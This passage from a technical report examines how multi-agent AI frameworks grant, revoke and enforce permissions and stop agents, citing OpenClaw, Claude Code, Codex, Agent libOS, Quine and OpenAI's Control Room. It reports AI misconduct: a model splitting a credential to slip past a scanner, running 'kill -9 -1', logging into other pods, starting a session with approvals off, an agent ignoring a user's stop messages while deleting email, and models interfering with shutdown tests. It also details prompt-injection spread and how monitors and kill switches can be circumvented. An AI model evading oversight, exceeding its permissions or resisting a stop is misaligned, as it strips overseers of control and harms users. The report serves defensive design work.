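The proof would still work, since removing tools from a set that lies within the role's resources cannot take it outside them. The framework would also have to remove the same tools from *b*'s descendants, or they could end up with more tools than *b*. The new function that removes tools would need protection, because an attacker who reached it could disable agents, though not gain any power.

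The paper argues for the registry by explaining which check would have refused each attack, but it does not measure an implementation. It does not report how much delay the checks would add or how often they would block legitimate work. Blocking legitimate work matters more in practice, because somebody has to write a set of tools for every role, and tasks do not always fit the roles.

### Corrections that miss a running child

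A child works from what it received at spawn. Suppose R tells B at 10:00 that it may run tests on a shared server, and at 10:05 the developer tells R that the server is now off limits. Only R's history contains the correction, so B is still using the server at 10:10. Similarly, if the developer deletes an instruction that an attacker planted in R's history, a child that copied the history earlier still has the instruction.

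Cai and colleagues demonstrated a related fault with a shared file. The main agent read the file, which contained the word SAFE, and recorded that it had verified the contents. Meanwhile, a subagent changed the word to COMPROMISED. Neither agent learned of the other's action, and the record of a successful check remained. Ordinary programs have the same problem whenever something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. The problem may be worse for agents, because an agent can work for hours from a copy made at the start.

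The researchers' remedy is a shared revision log, to which the framework can only add entries. Each entry records an update or a revocation, the piece of memory or the file concerned, and the time. Suppose a child received an item from piece *s* at time *t₀*. Before acting on the item, it checks the log, and the item is valid only if the log contains no entry

*(revoke, s, t)* with *t > t₀*.

If at 10:05 R revokes the permission to use the server, B finds the entry before its next test and stops using the server. The formal condition covers only revocations, but in the researchers' solution to the file problem, an update also triggers a new check, so a working version would need to look for both.

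An agent that has to consult the log may fail to do so or may misinterpret an entry. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest a stronger version in which the framework checks the log itself and rejects any write based on outdated information. Either version works only if the piece of memory that an action depends on can be identified. If R paraphrased the permission in B's task message, the framework may have no link between the paraphrase and the revoked original. The log also can't be used to distinguish a user's correction from an attacker's.

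OpenClaw enforces a check of this kind for private memory. It records the version of the parent's session when it spawns a child, and refuses the child access to that memory if somebody later resets the parent. OpenClaw applies its current general permission restrictions to children that are already running. However, the rules for the person who requested a child stay as they were when the child was spawned, unless the child receives a new message from an outside channel.

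A parent can also send the correction directly to the subagent. In Claude Code, a running subagent treats a message from the agent that launched it as normal direction for its task. OpenClaw can insert guidance into an active run or queue a notice for the next turn, though a server restart would erase the queued notice. These messages help only if the parent's model sends them and the subagent's model follows them. A permission that the framework checks at every call is easier to withdraw, because the change takes effect even if the subagent isn't told about it.

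### Capabilities in Agent libOS

Agent libOS, whose accounting is described in the section on budgets, records permissions in more detail than the proposed registry. Each capability specifies a resource, the actions permitted on it, who granted it, who holds it and which earlier grant it came from. It can also have an expiry time and a limited number of uses. For instance, A could let C read the payment code until 17:00, at most 50 times. A parent may pass on a capability unchanged or narrow it, but never widen it. An explicit denial overrides any permission.

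Zhang separates what an agent may ever do from what its present task requires. The host, meaning the trusted software and operators around the agents, can set a ceiling for each task. An action is then allowed only if the agent has the capability, the action falls under the ceiling, a fixed policy or a person approves it, and enough budget remains. A person's approval cannot make up for a missing capability. The system checks again immediately before the action, in case a permission has been withdrawn. When it restores an agent from a saved state, it leaves out permissions revoked since the save.

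Unlike the registry, this design allows grants to change during a run. They can expire, and the host can revoke them or sometimes add new ones. However, the design requires more trusted code, any part of which could contain a fault.

Agent libOS also labels data by sensitivity, and the labels stay attached when one agent passes the data to another. In the summariser example, D might copy the publishing key into its report, and R might then try to send the report to a website. The text would still be labelled sensitive, so the system would block the transfer unless the host had cleared that website or a person had approved that one transfer. A tool list could not block it, because R is allowed both to read the report and to fetch web pages.

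Zhang's own suite of 33 tasks checked for 119 possible unauthorised effects and 119 possible wrongful refusals, and found none of either. The tasks followed scripted plans, so they test the system's checks but not what a model might attempt. Zhang warns that the system is not a full sandbox. An agent that lacks permission for a certain action on the code repository can still carry it out through a program if it is allowed to run arbitrary programs.

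### Settings in Claude Code and Codex

In Claude Code and Codex, the person who defines a subagent makes most of the decisions about its tools and permissions. In Claude Code, the definition is a text file with an optional tool list and an optional permission mode, which determines when the framework prompts the user for approval.

The parent's permission mode can override the child's. If the main conversation skips permission prompts or accepts file edits automatically, so do its subagents, even if their definitions specify a stricter mode. OpenAI describes similar behaviour in Codex, where choices the user makes during a session, such as turning off the sandbox and approvals with `--yolo`, also apply to new children, whatever their definition files specify. A reviewer defined as read-only may therefore be able to write. In Claude Code, a short tool list is the more dependable restriction,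 because no permission mode gives a subagent a shell that its tool list omits.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces Codex's sandbox, which blocks network access by default. If D inherited a shell under that setting, it could perhaps read the publishing key but could not send it anywhere with a shell command.

| System | Can a child have permissions that its parent lacks? | Can permissions change while a child runs? |
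| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Capability registry (proposal) | No | No |
| Agent libOS | Not through delegation | Yes, by expiry, revocation or a decision of the host |
| OpenClaw, October 2026 | Only where the operator has named the target agent | Yes, except for the requesting person's rules |
| Claude Code, July 2026 | Yes, through outside tool servers named in its definition | Yes, by the user but not by another agent's message |
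| Codex, May 2026 | Yes, through its definition file | Documented only for new children |

In Claude Code and Codex, a subagent can have tools or permissions that its parent lacks, because a person writes the subagent's definition and can grant them there. Anthropic's example is a browser tester that connects to a browser-control server unavailable to the main conversation. For security reasons, Claude Code ignores server entries and permission modes in definitions that come with third-party add-ons.

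The tool list in a subagent's definition is a reliable limit only if agents cannot edit the definition. Claude Code reads definitions from ordinary folders and applies most edits within seconds, so an agent with write access to them could give its next subagent more tools. Claude Code normally requires approval for changes to those folders within a project, but not in the mode that skips permission prompts.

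## Which agent may stop which

The right to stop an agent is also a permission, but it applies to another agent. A framework must therefore define who holds the right and which agents each holder may stop. Seven parties could hold this right over a given subagent.

| Holder | Reason to allow it | Danger |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| The subagent itself | It can end when its work is finished or has become pointless | It may hang, or carry on when it should stop |
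| Its parent | The parent set the task and needs the result | The parent may hang, end or be compromised |
| Any ancestor | A stop remains possible if the parent fails | More agents can stop work they know little about |
| The root agent | It coordinates the whole tree | If compromised, it can end everything |
| A sibling | It may notice a conflict, such as two agents editing one file | It can disable work that it has no responsibility for |
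| A separate supervisor | It doesn't depend on the agents it watches | It may misjudge work that it sees only from outside |
| The user | The agents work on the user's behalf | The user may be away or unaware that the subagent exists |

Products differ in which agents may stop others. In Anthropic's experimental agent teams, several Claude Code sessions work together under a lead session. According to the developer blog alexop.dev, the lead sends a teammate a shutdown request, and the teammate approves it. According to a guide on skills.sh, the teammate can also reject the request. This lets it finish writing a file first, but it also means the lead can't stop a teammate this way unless the teammate agrees. The user can interrupt a teammate directly.

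OpenAI's API for running several agents in one request gives both the root agent and its subagents an action for interrupting another agent's turn without deleting its context. The documentation doesn't limit this action to parents, but the software may, so siblings may not be able to interrupt each other. In OpenClaw, users have had their own command for killing one or all of the current session's subagents.

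### The rule and a chain of four agents

Cai and colleagues propose a default rule. If *κ(a)* is the set of agent *a*'s capabilities, *E* the set of parent–child pairs and *a₀* the root agent, then

*Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) and ((a, b) ∈ E or a = a₀)*.

An agent may stop another only if it holds the kill capability and is either the other's direct parent or the root agent. Explicitly authorising a particular agent can override this default. In the example tree, R could stop A, B and C, and A could stop C, if R and A both hold the capability.

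A longer chain shows a problem with the rule. Suppose the same four agents form a single line, in which R spawns A, A spawns B, and B spawns C:

```
R → A → B → C
```

Agent A is an ancestor of agent C but is neither C's direct parent nor the root, so under the formula A may not stop C. Under the explanation below the formula, however, direct parents and the root may terminate "any of their descendants", which for A includes C. The proposed capability registry is stricter than both, because only C's direct parent can hold the right to stop C.

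| Agent that wants to stop C | Formula | Explanation below it | Registry |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| R, the root | Yes | Yes | No |
| A, the grandparent | No | Yes | No |
| B, the parent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the registry is read literally, B can't stop even its own child C, because the registry fixes B's capabilities when B starts, before B has any children for them to name. A working version would probably give B a general kill capability and check that the target is B's child whenever B tries to use it.

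The difference matters when B hangs, for instance because a tool it called never returns. B can't stop C while B is waiting. A may stop B, but if that doesn't also stop C, C becomes an orphan that only R may stop. R might have no record of C, since C reports only to B. A would then have to find out about C, notify R and wait for R to stop it.

If agent A spawns B and B spawns C, a rule that agents may stop only their direct children hardly protects C. When stopping B also stops its descendants, A can still stop C by stopping B, so the rule just makes A stop more agents than necessary. The argument for the rule is that B knows why it spawned C and may wait for a report that never comes if A stops C without telling it. Notifying B would solve that, so letting agents stop any of their descendants seems better.

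Adding A also provides a backup when B and R are unavailable. Suppose each ancestor is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others. Under the formula, B and R are both unavailable 1% of the time, and adding A reduces this to 0.1%. However, adding A also increases the chance of misuse. If each ancestor has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one agent with the right to stop the subagent is compromised rises from about 2% to 3%. Real failures are less independent than these calculations assume, because a compromised parent can pass malicious text to its children.

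### A subagent that stopped its sibling

Cai and colleagues tested the rule on OpenClaw with two subagents of the same main agent. BTC Reporter held a continuing conversation and had to report the price of Bitcoin every 30 minutes. BTC Tracker had a single task, updating the price every ten seconds for an hour, so that it would still be running when the test began. The researchers then told BTC Reporter, in its own conversation, to terminate BTC Tracker. BTC Reporter found and stopped BTC Tracker partway through its task, without approval from the main agent.

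The people who gave this order were entitled to stop BTC Tracker, so the test shows that a check is missing, but not that a subagent would attack its sibling unprompted. The check matters because the same order could come from an attacker's text in the subagent's history. According to the researchers, a compromised subagent could also use tools it doesn't need for its own job to take over the job of the sibling it had stopped. They expect the owner to notice such a stop. That seems likely when a price stops updating, but less likely when a reviewer goes silent, because the silence looks like a review without findings.

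OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a related fault in OpenClaw and rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. Subagents at the lowest permitted level still had the tool for controlling other subagents. When one of them used it, OpenClaw checked the request against the parent's authority instead of the subagent's own. In the example tree, the change to the rule looks like this:

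- Before the fix, B could control every run that R had started except B itself, which included A.
- After the fix, B can control only its own descendants, and it has none.

Besides killing A, B could use the fault to steer it by giving it new instructions, which A would carry out with its own tools. A subagent with few permissions could thus use those of a sibling with more.

OpenClaw fixed the fault in version 2026.3.11 by removing the control tool from subagents at the lowest level and rejecting requests to steer or kill anything outside the caller's descendants. Cai and colleagues tested version "3.13", which probably means 2026.3.13. If so, BTC Reporter stopped its sibling after the fix. It may have used a route that the fix did not cover, such as the shell, since the researchers had enabled command-line access. The paper does not identify the tool call, so the cause is uncertain.

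Hermes and Agent Zero, the other two frameworks in the study, do not have this failure because their subagents each handle a single task and hold no continuing conversation in which somebody could tell one to stop another. According to Cai and colleagues, neither framework has a way to terminate subagents during a run. This protects sibling subagents from one another, but presumably leaves a parent unable to stop a runaway child.

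### Refusing a stop or asking the parent

Cai and colleagues describe their remedy in two ways that amount to different designs. In one, the registry rejects BTC Reporter's request unconditionally because BTC Reporter is not BTC Tracker's parent. In the other, the framework suspends the request and forwards it to the main agent, which may approve it.

If the framework refuses B's request to stop A, the refusal is quick and no argument can change it. But if B notices that A is deleting files by mistake, B can only report this to R. If the framework instead forwards the request to R, the request serves as the report, and the framework can stop A as soon as R approves. However, R's model then makes the decision, and a persuasive request might deceive it. Forwarding also doesn't work while R hangs, and a compromised B could send enough requests to use up R's budget.

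The researchers argue that ordinary checks on a kill command are not enough here, because the stop came from the subagent's reasoning and not from a separate tool call. They want the check to apply in either case. But a model's reasoning cannot stop anything by itself. Some action has to follow, and a check binds only the actions that pass through its enforcement point. B could try to stop A in at least three ways:

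1. B calls the framework's stop tool. The registry can check this request against the agent tree.
2. B runs a shell command that kills A's processes. The framework sees a shell command, and the operating system decides whether to allow the kill.
3. B sends A a message claiming that the developer has cancelled the review. If A believes it and finishes, nobody has asked the framework to stop anything.

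The third way requires only that one agent can send messages to the other. OpenAI's code change *Change multi-agent to use path-like system instead of uuids* gives each Codex agent an address based on its place in the tree and lets any agent contact any other. It doesn't define which agents may stop which. A framework could label messages from siblings as carrying no authority, as Claude Code does with subagents' reports, but the label would work only if the receiving model followed it.

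In two later OpenClaw faults, the checks on subagents did not cover every path. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35662* (2026), versions before 2026.3.22 did not apply the limits on control to sending messages, so subagents at the lowest level could message sessions outside their scope. OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) reports that before version 2026.4.22, a restricted subagent could start a different type of child session, called an ACP session, that did not inherit the limits on control, depth or number of children. OSV rates both as less severe than the first fault, at 5.3 and 2.3.

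### A command to kill every process

An agent may have the ability to stop something without the authority to do so. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a case involving an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The model had many stuck `find` processes, which search for files, and every shell command hung. It responded with this command:

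```
kill -9 -1
```

The `-9` selects a signal that ends a process immediately, before it can save its work. The `-1` replaces the usual process number and selects every process that the sender has permission to kill. The command would have applied to all such processes in the model's pod, an isolated group of programs on a shared cluster of computers.

The command timed out without executing, so it killed nothing. After earlier incidents, OpenAI had paused access to the model, added safeguards, and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The model issued the command during this replay, not in ordinary use. The safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before but missed this command, which OpenAI judged to be low severity. OpenAI does not report that other agents were running in the pod, so the case is weak evidence about agents stopping each other.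 The model was probably just trying to clear a fault.

Still, the command was far too broad for that purpose. Schmalbach, in *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung*, points out that the processes it could kill depended on the model's permissions across the pod, not on which processes were stuck. Asking an agent to repair a hung shell authorises it, at most, to end the stuck processes.

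The same gap exists in an agent tree because operating systems generally base permission to kill a process on user accounts, not on which agent is another's parent. Suppose R, A, B and C run as four processes under one account, and each has a shell. Any of them can then kill any other, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of killer and target. The rule of Cai and colleagues permits four of these, R killing each of the others and A killing C. The other eight are possible but not permitted.

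An agent can also have the authority to stop another agent but lack the means to do it. In the same replay, OpenAI's model used its shell to start a second Codex session with approvals turned off, although its task did not require this. If C did this, R would have good reason to stop the new session, but the session might not appear in the framework's record of the tree, so R's stop tool might be unable to find it.

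### What separate processes add

Process isolation limits which programs an agent can stop by running each agent's programs under a separate account or in a separate container, a closed environment with its own view of files and processes. If an agent then ran `kill -9 -1`, the command would reach only that agent's own programs. Isolation also makes a legitimate stop more reliable, since software outside the container can end everything inside it, whatever the agent's model is doing.

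The framework also has to prevent agents from stopping its own process. A subagent whose shell ran under the same account as OpenClaw's shared Gateway process could kill the Gateway, which would also end the agent loops of the subagent's parent and siblings. So separating the agents' shells from the framework probably matters more than separating them from each other.

A framework still needs to check who may use its stop tool on which agent, even when subagents are isolated. In the OpenClaw fault that OSV describes, sandboxed subagents could kill a sibling without touching its process directly, because they sent the request to the framework, which had the power to carry it out.

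An agent with the right credentials can also get past the isolation between containers. During OpenAI's replay, the model logged in to its owner's other running pods without a good reason. It tried other employees' pods too, but failed to log in. Isolation keeps B away from A only if B's container also has no credentials for A's.

Separate containers use more memory and take longer to start, and A can't review files that are only in B's container. A developer could have agents that only read files share a container, and give each agent that has a shell its own.

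### Wrong stops and late stops

A stop can be wrong because the agent was doing useful work, or because it came too late. Whoever decides usually cannot be sure which mistake is more likely. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is malfunctioning, *H* the harm it will do if it is and nobody stops it, and *W* the cost of stopping it if it is working properly. Stopping is better on average when

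*pH > (1 − p)W*, or equivalently *p > W/(W + H)*.

Suppose B may be stuck in a loop, sending 200,000 tokens per call and making three calls a minute. At $3 per million input tokens, that costs $1.80 a minute, or $18 over the ten minutes until the developer returns. If stopping B would throw away $2 of good work when it isn't in a loop, R should stop B once the probability of a loop exceeds 2/(2 + 18), or 10%. If B may be deleting a customer's data, *H* is so large that a slight suspicion is enough to justify stopping it.

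If the stopped agent checks others, the tokens already spent are the smaller part of *W*. Suppose A's review has cost $3 so far, and such reviews find a $2,000 fault in one change out of 20. If R releases the change without the review, a wrongful stop costs $3 plus an expected $100. With *H* still at $18, the threshold rises to 103/121, or about 85%. If the framework blocks the release until a review arrives, the expected $100 disappears and the threshold drops to 3/21, or about 14%. Treating a missing review as a failed one makes it safer to stop a misbehaving reviewer and removes most of what an attacker would gain by stopping one that works properly.

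Pausing any agent lowers *W*, because the agent's context survives and somebody can resume it. A framework could therefore let more parties pause an agent than end it. For instance, it could let B pause A for two minutes while R decides, which would combine the speed of a direct stop with the parent's approval. But a compromised B could pause A repeatedly, so each agent would need a limit on pauses.

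The framework must also prevent other agents from undoing a pause. OpenAI's code change *Make interrupt state not final for multi-agents* addresses this in Codex by not notifying the parent when the user interrupts a subagent. A parent that is waiting for the subagent keeps waiting. OpenAI did this so that the parent would not immediately ask the subagent to restart, but the parent may wait a long time for a report that the subagent has stopped working on.

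An old order to stop agent B could end the wrong agent if B has ended and a replacement has taken over its session. OpenClaw guards against this by recording the owner and identity of each child's original session. If that identity conflicts with the session now in its place, OpenClaw leaves the child's work alone and reports that it found the run but did not kill it. When the target is uncertain, this avoids stopping the wrong agent but can delay a valid stop. The person who gave the order has to read the reply, because the child may still be running.

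### When the parent is compromised

Requiring a parent's approval assumes that the parent is more trustworthy than the agent asking for the stop. Suppose R reads a bug report containing an attacker's instructions and follows them. R can then refuse every request to stop a child that is carrying out the attack. It can also stop A before A reports the fault that the attacker wants to exploit, and this satisfies the rule of Cai and colleagues because R is A's parent and the root agent.

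Asking another ancestor may not help. The researchers prove that if malicious text enters the root's memory and every spawn copies the parent's whole memory, the text reaches every descendant. Subagents that start with only a task message may escape it if R leaves the text out of that message. But a compromised R could still use the message to tell A to overlook the fault.

An agent that checks R therefore needs protection from R. One way to provide it is to place a supervisor outside the tree that may pause any agent in the tree and that none of them can stop. The supervisor is neither a parent nor the root, so under the rule it needs explicit authorisation to do this. Cai and colleagues allow such exceptions when they introduce the rule but omit them when they restate it as a condition that every framework should meet. Applied literally, that condition would make even an authorised stop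 by the supervisor a violation.

The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model works much like such a supervisor. It reviews the whole session as well as single actions, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a forbidden action. In an earlier incident, the model split an access credential into two disguised pieces to get it past a scanner. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to get around a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

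If the monitor can only pause work, its mistakes do little harm while a user is available. During an unattended night, though, a false alarm could halt work for hours. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A monitor can also miss a command it should stop, as happened with `kill -9 -1`.

A developer without such a monitor can still take the reviewer, A, out of R's control by starting A directly instead of letting R spawn it, giving R no way to stop or message A, and blocking the release until A's report arrives.

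## Carrying out a stop across an agent tree

Suppose the developer, who has the right to stop every agent, orders the whole tree to stop. R is waiting for reports, and A is waiting for C. B is running the tests and has a second job in a queue, and C's background search is still reading files. If the framework ends only R's loop, A, B, C, the queued job and the search all continue. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the same difficulty on a larger scale, where powerful AI systems run across many computers, so nobody can stop one by unplugging a single machine. Companies are therefore combining software that detects suspicious behaviour with ways to stop agents and shut down the resources they use.

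### Why blocking comes first

A framework that controls the whole tree could carry out the order like this:

```
stop_tree(root):
    mark root as stopping          # every spawn below root now fails
    cancel queued jobs below root
    for each agent in the tree:
        end its loop
        end the processes it started
    revoke the credentials given to the tree
    while anything below root is still active:
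        try again, and report what will not stop
    keep the transcripts, the logs and the result of each step
```

The developer only has to identify the root. If A requests another child, the framework follows A's ancestors up to R, finds the mark and refuses. No descendants can be added once R is marked, so the framework can list them then. It must check for the mark and record a new child in a single step, protected by a lock like the one on a shared budget. Otherwise it could approve A's request just before R is marked, list the tree, and then create a child that is missing from the list.

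Suppose that every agent spawns one child every ten seconds and nothing caps their number. The population doubles every ten seconds, so *N₀* agents become

*N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/10)*

after *t* seconds. A delay of 35 seconds multiplies the population by 2^3.5, or about 11, which turns the four agents of the example into about 45. Because the agents spawn in rounds, the true multiple would lie between 8 and 16, depending on whether three or four rounds fall within the delay.

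Ending agents one at a time can fail if new spawns aren't blocked. If each agent can start one child every ten seconds, a hundred agents would start up to a hundred more in that time, while a routine that ends five agents a second would end only 50. Many of those 50 would already have spawned a child, so the tree would keep growing. A single survivor could rebuild the tree, with 31 descendants after 50 seconds.

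A concurrency cap limits how many agents can run at once, but each agent the developer stops frees a slot that a remaining agent can fill with a new subagent. Queued jobs can fill freed slots too. If eight subagents are running and 30 are waiting, stopping the eight lets the next eight start. The framework therefore has to cancel queued jobs before it stops the agents that are running.

The later steps can be done in a different order. If C is sending customer data to an outside server, revoking its credentials or cutting its network connection may end the harm sooner than finding its processes. But revoking the credentials early can hinder cleanup, which may need them, for instance, to withdraw an incomplete upload.

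### Cascade stops and orphans

Without a cascade stop, stopping A leaves C running as an orphan, a subagent whose parent has ended. In OpenClaw, whether a stop cascades depends on the command.

| Request in OpenClaw | What it stops | What it leaves |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| `/stop` typed in the parent's chat | The session's work, its queues and its tree of active children | Other sessions |
| `sessions.abort` for a whole session | The session's work and its descendants | Queued follow-ups, unless the caller also asks to clear them |
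| `chat.abort` naming one run | That run, its children and their descendants | Unrelated runs and queues in the same session |
| `chat.abort` naming no run | The parent's work | All its children |

If a developer connects a stop button to `chat.abort` without naming a run, each press would therefore create orphans. A wide stop can also do damage, because typing `/stop` to end one faulty review ends the tests as well. The developer can avoid this by naming the run that started the review, provided the tests belong to a different run.

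OpenClaw leaves children running when a parent finishes or times out. This suits a long job that should outlast the conversation that started it, but somebody has to find the job later to stop it, so the record linking C to its ancestors must remain after A ends.

A finished child can also restart a stopped parent, because OpenClaw wakes the waiting agent when a child reports its result. A stop in OpenClaw therefore cancels pending deliveries from the selected children, including those that had already finished, and keeps their results for inspection.

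Cancellation can succeed for some children and fail for others. OpenClaw's `/stop` returns how many children stopped and how many did not, and treats an incomplete stop as an error. Resetting a conversation also cancels its unfinished subagents. If any fail to stop, OpenClaw reports a failure before it clears the conversation, so the user can inspect the remaining tasks and retry.

Claude Code and Codex both let a user stop one subagent. The dollar cap in Anthropic's kit for building agents combines a stop with a block on spawning. In Codex, a user who interrupts a subagent and wants the waiting parent to move on must also tell the parent. When a person stops agents one at a time, it is usually better to start with the parents, because a parent whose child disappears may start a replacement, while an orphaned child can no longer receive new work from its parent.

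### Restarts and triggers

Killing OpenClaw's shared Gateway process can be a less effective way to stop an agent tree than typing `/stop`. According to OpenClaw, subagents interrupted by a restart resume in their old sessions once the Gateway has restored the authority of the person who started them. This helps after a crash, but a runaway tree may also come back after a user restarts the Gateway to get rid of it.

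A restart does not revive subagents that an explicit stop has ended, so it is safer to stop the tree before restarting. Changing the shared login credential also prevents the old work from continuing, because the Gateway rechecks the original user's authority before resuming a subagent.

Many servers also run under a supervisor program that restarts any process that crashes. If the developer kills an agent's process directly instead of stopping it through the supervisor, the supervisor may start a new one within seconds.

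Triggers cause a similar problem in business software. ServiceNow lets administrators stop its agents' running plans. To keep an agent from starting again during the investigation, an administrator must then deactivate or delete its trigger, and can also switch off the agent itself. If the trigger fires every few seconds, deactivating the trigger before stopping the plans is probably better, given the arithmetic above.

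### Signals and waiting in Quine

*Quine* (Ke, 2026) runs every agent as an ordinary operating-system process, so the operating system's own tools can stop it. An agent creates a child with `fork` and may wait for it to finish. The child ends with `exit`, which passes the parent a number from 0 to 255, where 0 means success and any other number means failure. In one exploratory run, an agent had to search 1,000 files in eight turns. It started ten children, and some of those started a total of 25 more, making 36 agents on three levels.

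To stop a process, a user or program sends it a signal, a short notice that the operating system delivers. Three signals matter most here:

- SIGTERM requests an orderly end. A program can respond by saving its work first, or it can ignore the signal.
- SIGKILL ends the process immediately, and no program can block it.
- SIGSTOP freezes the process until another signal lets it continue.

In Quine, the conventional program around the model receives these signals, so stopping the agent does not depend on the model's output. Killing the local process ends the agent, although the provider may still finish generating the current reply and bill for it.

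A common procedure is to send SIGTERM, wait ten seconds, and send SIGKILL to any process still running. Stopping all 36 agents at once this way takes about ten seconds, while stopping them one after another can take six minutes.

A parent calls `wait` to confirm that a child has ended. The call returns when the child ends, and its result shows whether the child exited by itself or a signal killed it. But if somebody kills A while C is running, A can no longer wait for C. Ke lists child processes that the parent doesn't wait for among the things that an exit releases, but releasing a child does not end it. Under POSIX, the standard Quine relies on, C gets a new parent, usually process number 1, and keeps running.

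A process tree therefore needs a cascade stop too. One signal can reach a whole process group, but a process can leave its group. Linux also has control groups, which Ke mentions as a way to limit resources. A process generally cannot leave its control group without special permissions, and recent versions of Linux can kill every process in a control group with a single operation. That operation also kills processes created while it is running, which solves the problem of the growing list.

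A process number reliably identifies the agent to stop only while its process exists. A Quine agent whose context window fills up can replace itself with a fresh copy, and one did so nine times during a long reading task. The agent keeps its process number each time, so a stop order issued before a replacement still reaches it. After the process ends, however, the operating system can give its number to an unrelated program, and a late stop order could kill that program instead.

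### Half-finished actions

If B has uploaded three of five release files when the stop arrives, killing B leaves those three online. Ke notes that an operating system can end a process but does not undo its effects, such as changed files or sent messages. Ke would like agents to have "rollback without amnesia", which would reverse an agent's effects while preserving what it had learned. Quine does not offer this, and some effects cannot be reversed, such as an email that somebody has already read.

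An action with an unknown outcome is harder to clean up. If B sends a request to publish the release and stops running before the reply arrives, B's history contains the request but no result. The release may already be public, so repeating the request could publish it twice. The developer can query the publishing service, or can set B up to attach a unique identifier to each request so that the service ignores duplicates. In OpenClaw, subagents that resume after a restart check uncertain tool results before they continue. When a parent reuses an interrupted child, OpenClaw restores the child's conversation but does not repeat the interrupted command.

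A short grace period would avoid some of these cases. The framework could refuse new tool calls at once and give running ones ten seconds to finish. The delay is sensible for an upload but harmful when a command is deleting customer records, so the developer has to decide in advance whether each tool gets one.

The framework should log each action before it starts and again when it ends, because a process that receives SIGKILL has no time to write anything. If an action has a start entry but no end entry, somebody must check its outcome. OpenClaw keeps the results of stopped subagents, but if a developer has set its cleanup option to "delete", the run and its transcript may be gone.

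### What each stopping point leaves running

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Intelligibberish's *Meta's AI Alignment Director Told Her Agent to Stop. It Didn't* (2026) reports that the agent had ignored an instruction to confirm before acting. According to AI Productivity, Yue typed three messages from her phone, including "Stop don't do anything", and the agent kept going until she ran to her computer and killed it there. One account reports that she lost her entire inbox, and the other reports that she lost 200 emails.

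When Yue later asked the agent whether it had received her messages, it confirmed that it had and that it had violated them. This does not establish when the model first read them, since an agent can read a new message only between steps. As reported, none of the three messages was OpenClaw's `/stop` command, so all three relied on the model to follow them.

Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, including trials by Palisade Research that Mint's *Dodgy aides* describes. A stop should therefore not need the agent's consent. The system can still ask the agent to stop first, but a mechanism outside the model has to enforce the stop within a fixed time.

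| Stopping point | What it ends | What may keep running |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Instruction to the agent | Whatever the model chooses to end | Everything |
| Framework cancellation | The agent loop and, with a cascade, recorded descendants | Background commands and agents started through a shell |
| Process kill | The selected processes | Children outside the selection, and work on other machines |
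| Refusal of model output | The agent's ability to choose further actions | Scripts and commands already started |
| Credential revocation | New access to the services concerned | Local work, and access that the agent has already obtained |
| Network isolation | Traffic across the boundary | Local processes, and jobs that outside services have accepted |

C's background search shows why one of these methods is rarely enough. Refusing model output would stop C from choosing another action, but the search would continue. Canceling C could also leave the search running. When someone stops a parent, OpenClaw also ends ordinary commands that the parent's children left running, but not those that an agent deliberately started as independent background work. Killing C's control group would end the search if the search ran on the same machine.

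### Control Room

OpenAI has built a stop that works by refusing model output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI announced it on 9 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) goes through the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job's code registers with Control Room and receives a job ID.
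2. The code attaches this ID to every request for model output.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room before it fulfils a request.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room marks the ID as stopped and denies the next check. The engine then refuses the request.

A job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI placed the check in the engine because the engines share a small number of uniform code paths. Researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, so OpenAI considers that code a poor place for a critical safeguard.

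The job ID serves the same purpose as the mark on R in the sequence above. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a stop applies to every model and engine a job uses. If every agent in a tree sends the same ID, one stop cuts them all off, including unlisted orphans. It would miss an agent that obtained model output by another route. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

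The delay occurs because an engine that receives permission caches the answer and reuses it for a short time. For a job that sends 100 requests a second, caching each answer for 30 seconds would replace 3,000 checks with one. But if the stop order arrives just after the engine has cached a permission, the engine keeps generating output until that permission expires. OpenAI gives the maximum delay as 35 seconds and is working to reduce it to zero.

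An agent that makes three model calls a minute can make one or two more in 35 seconds, and a thousand such agents in one job can make about 1,750. They could also spawn more agents in that time, unless the job's own software blocks spawning as soon as someone orders the stop.

The job's code keeps running after the stop. The engine refuses its requests for output, but the code can still do anything that doesn't need a model. If an agent wrote and launched a script before the stop, Control Room would not end the script. OpenAI would also need to kill the script's process or cut its network access.

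If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests, which engineers call failing closed. An attacker therefore cannot resume a stopped job by disabling the service. But a fault in this one service can halt research across the company. The Insider reports that this rule already applied to research on frontier models at the time of the announcement, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

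Stopping a single job can spare the others, but a broad pause is useful when nobody yet knows which runs are affected. After its agents broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each run to decide which could safely resume.

The figures for Control Room come from OpenAI. CIOL points out that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system under different conditions. OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

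### Kill switches for companies

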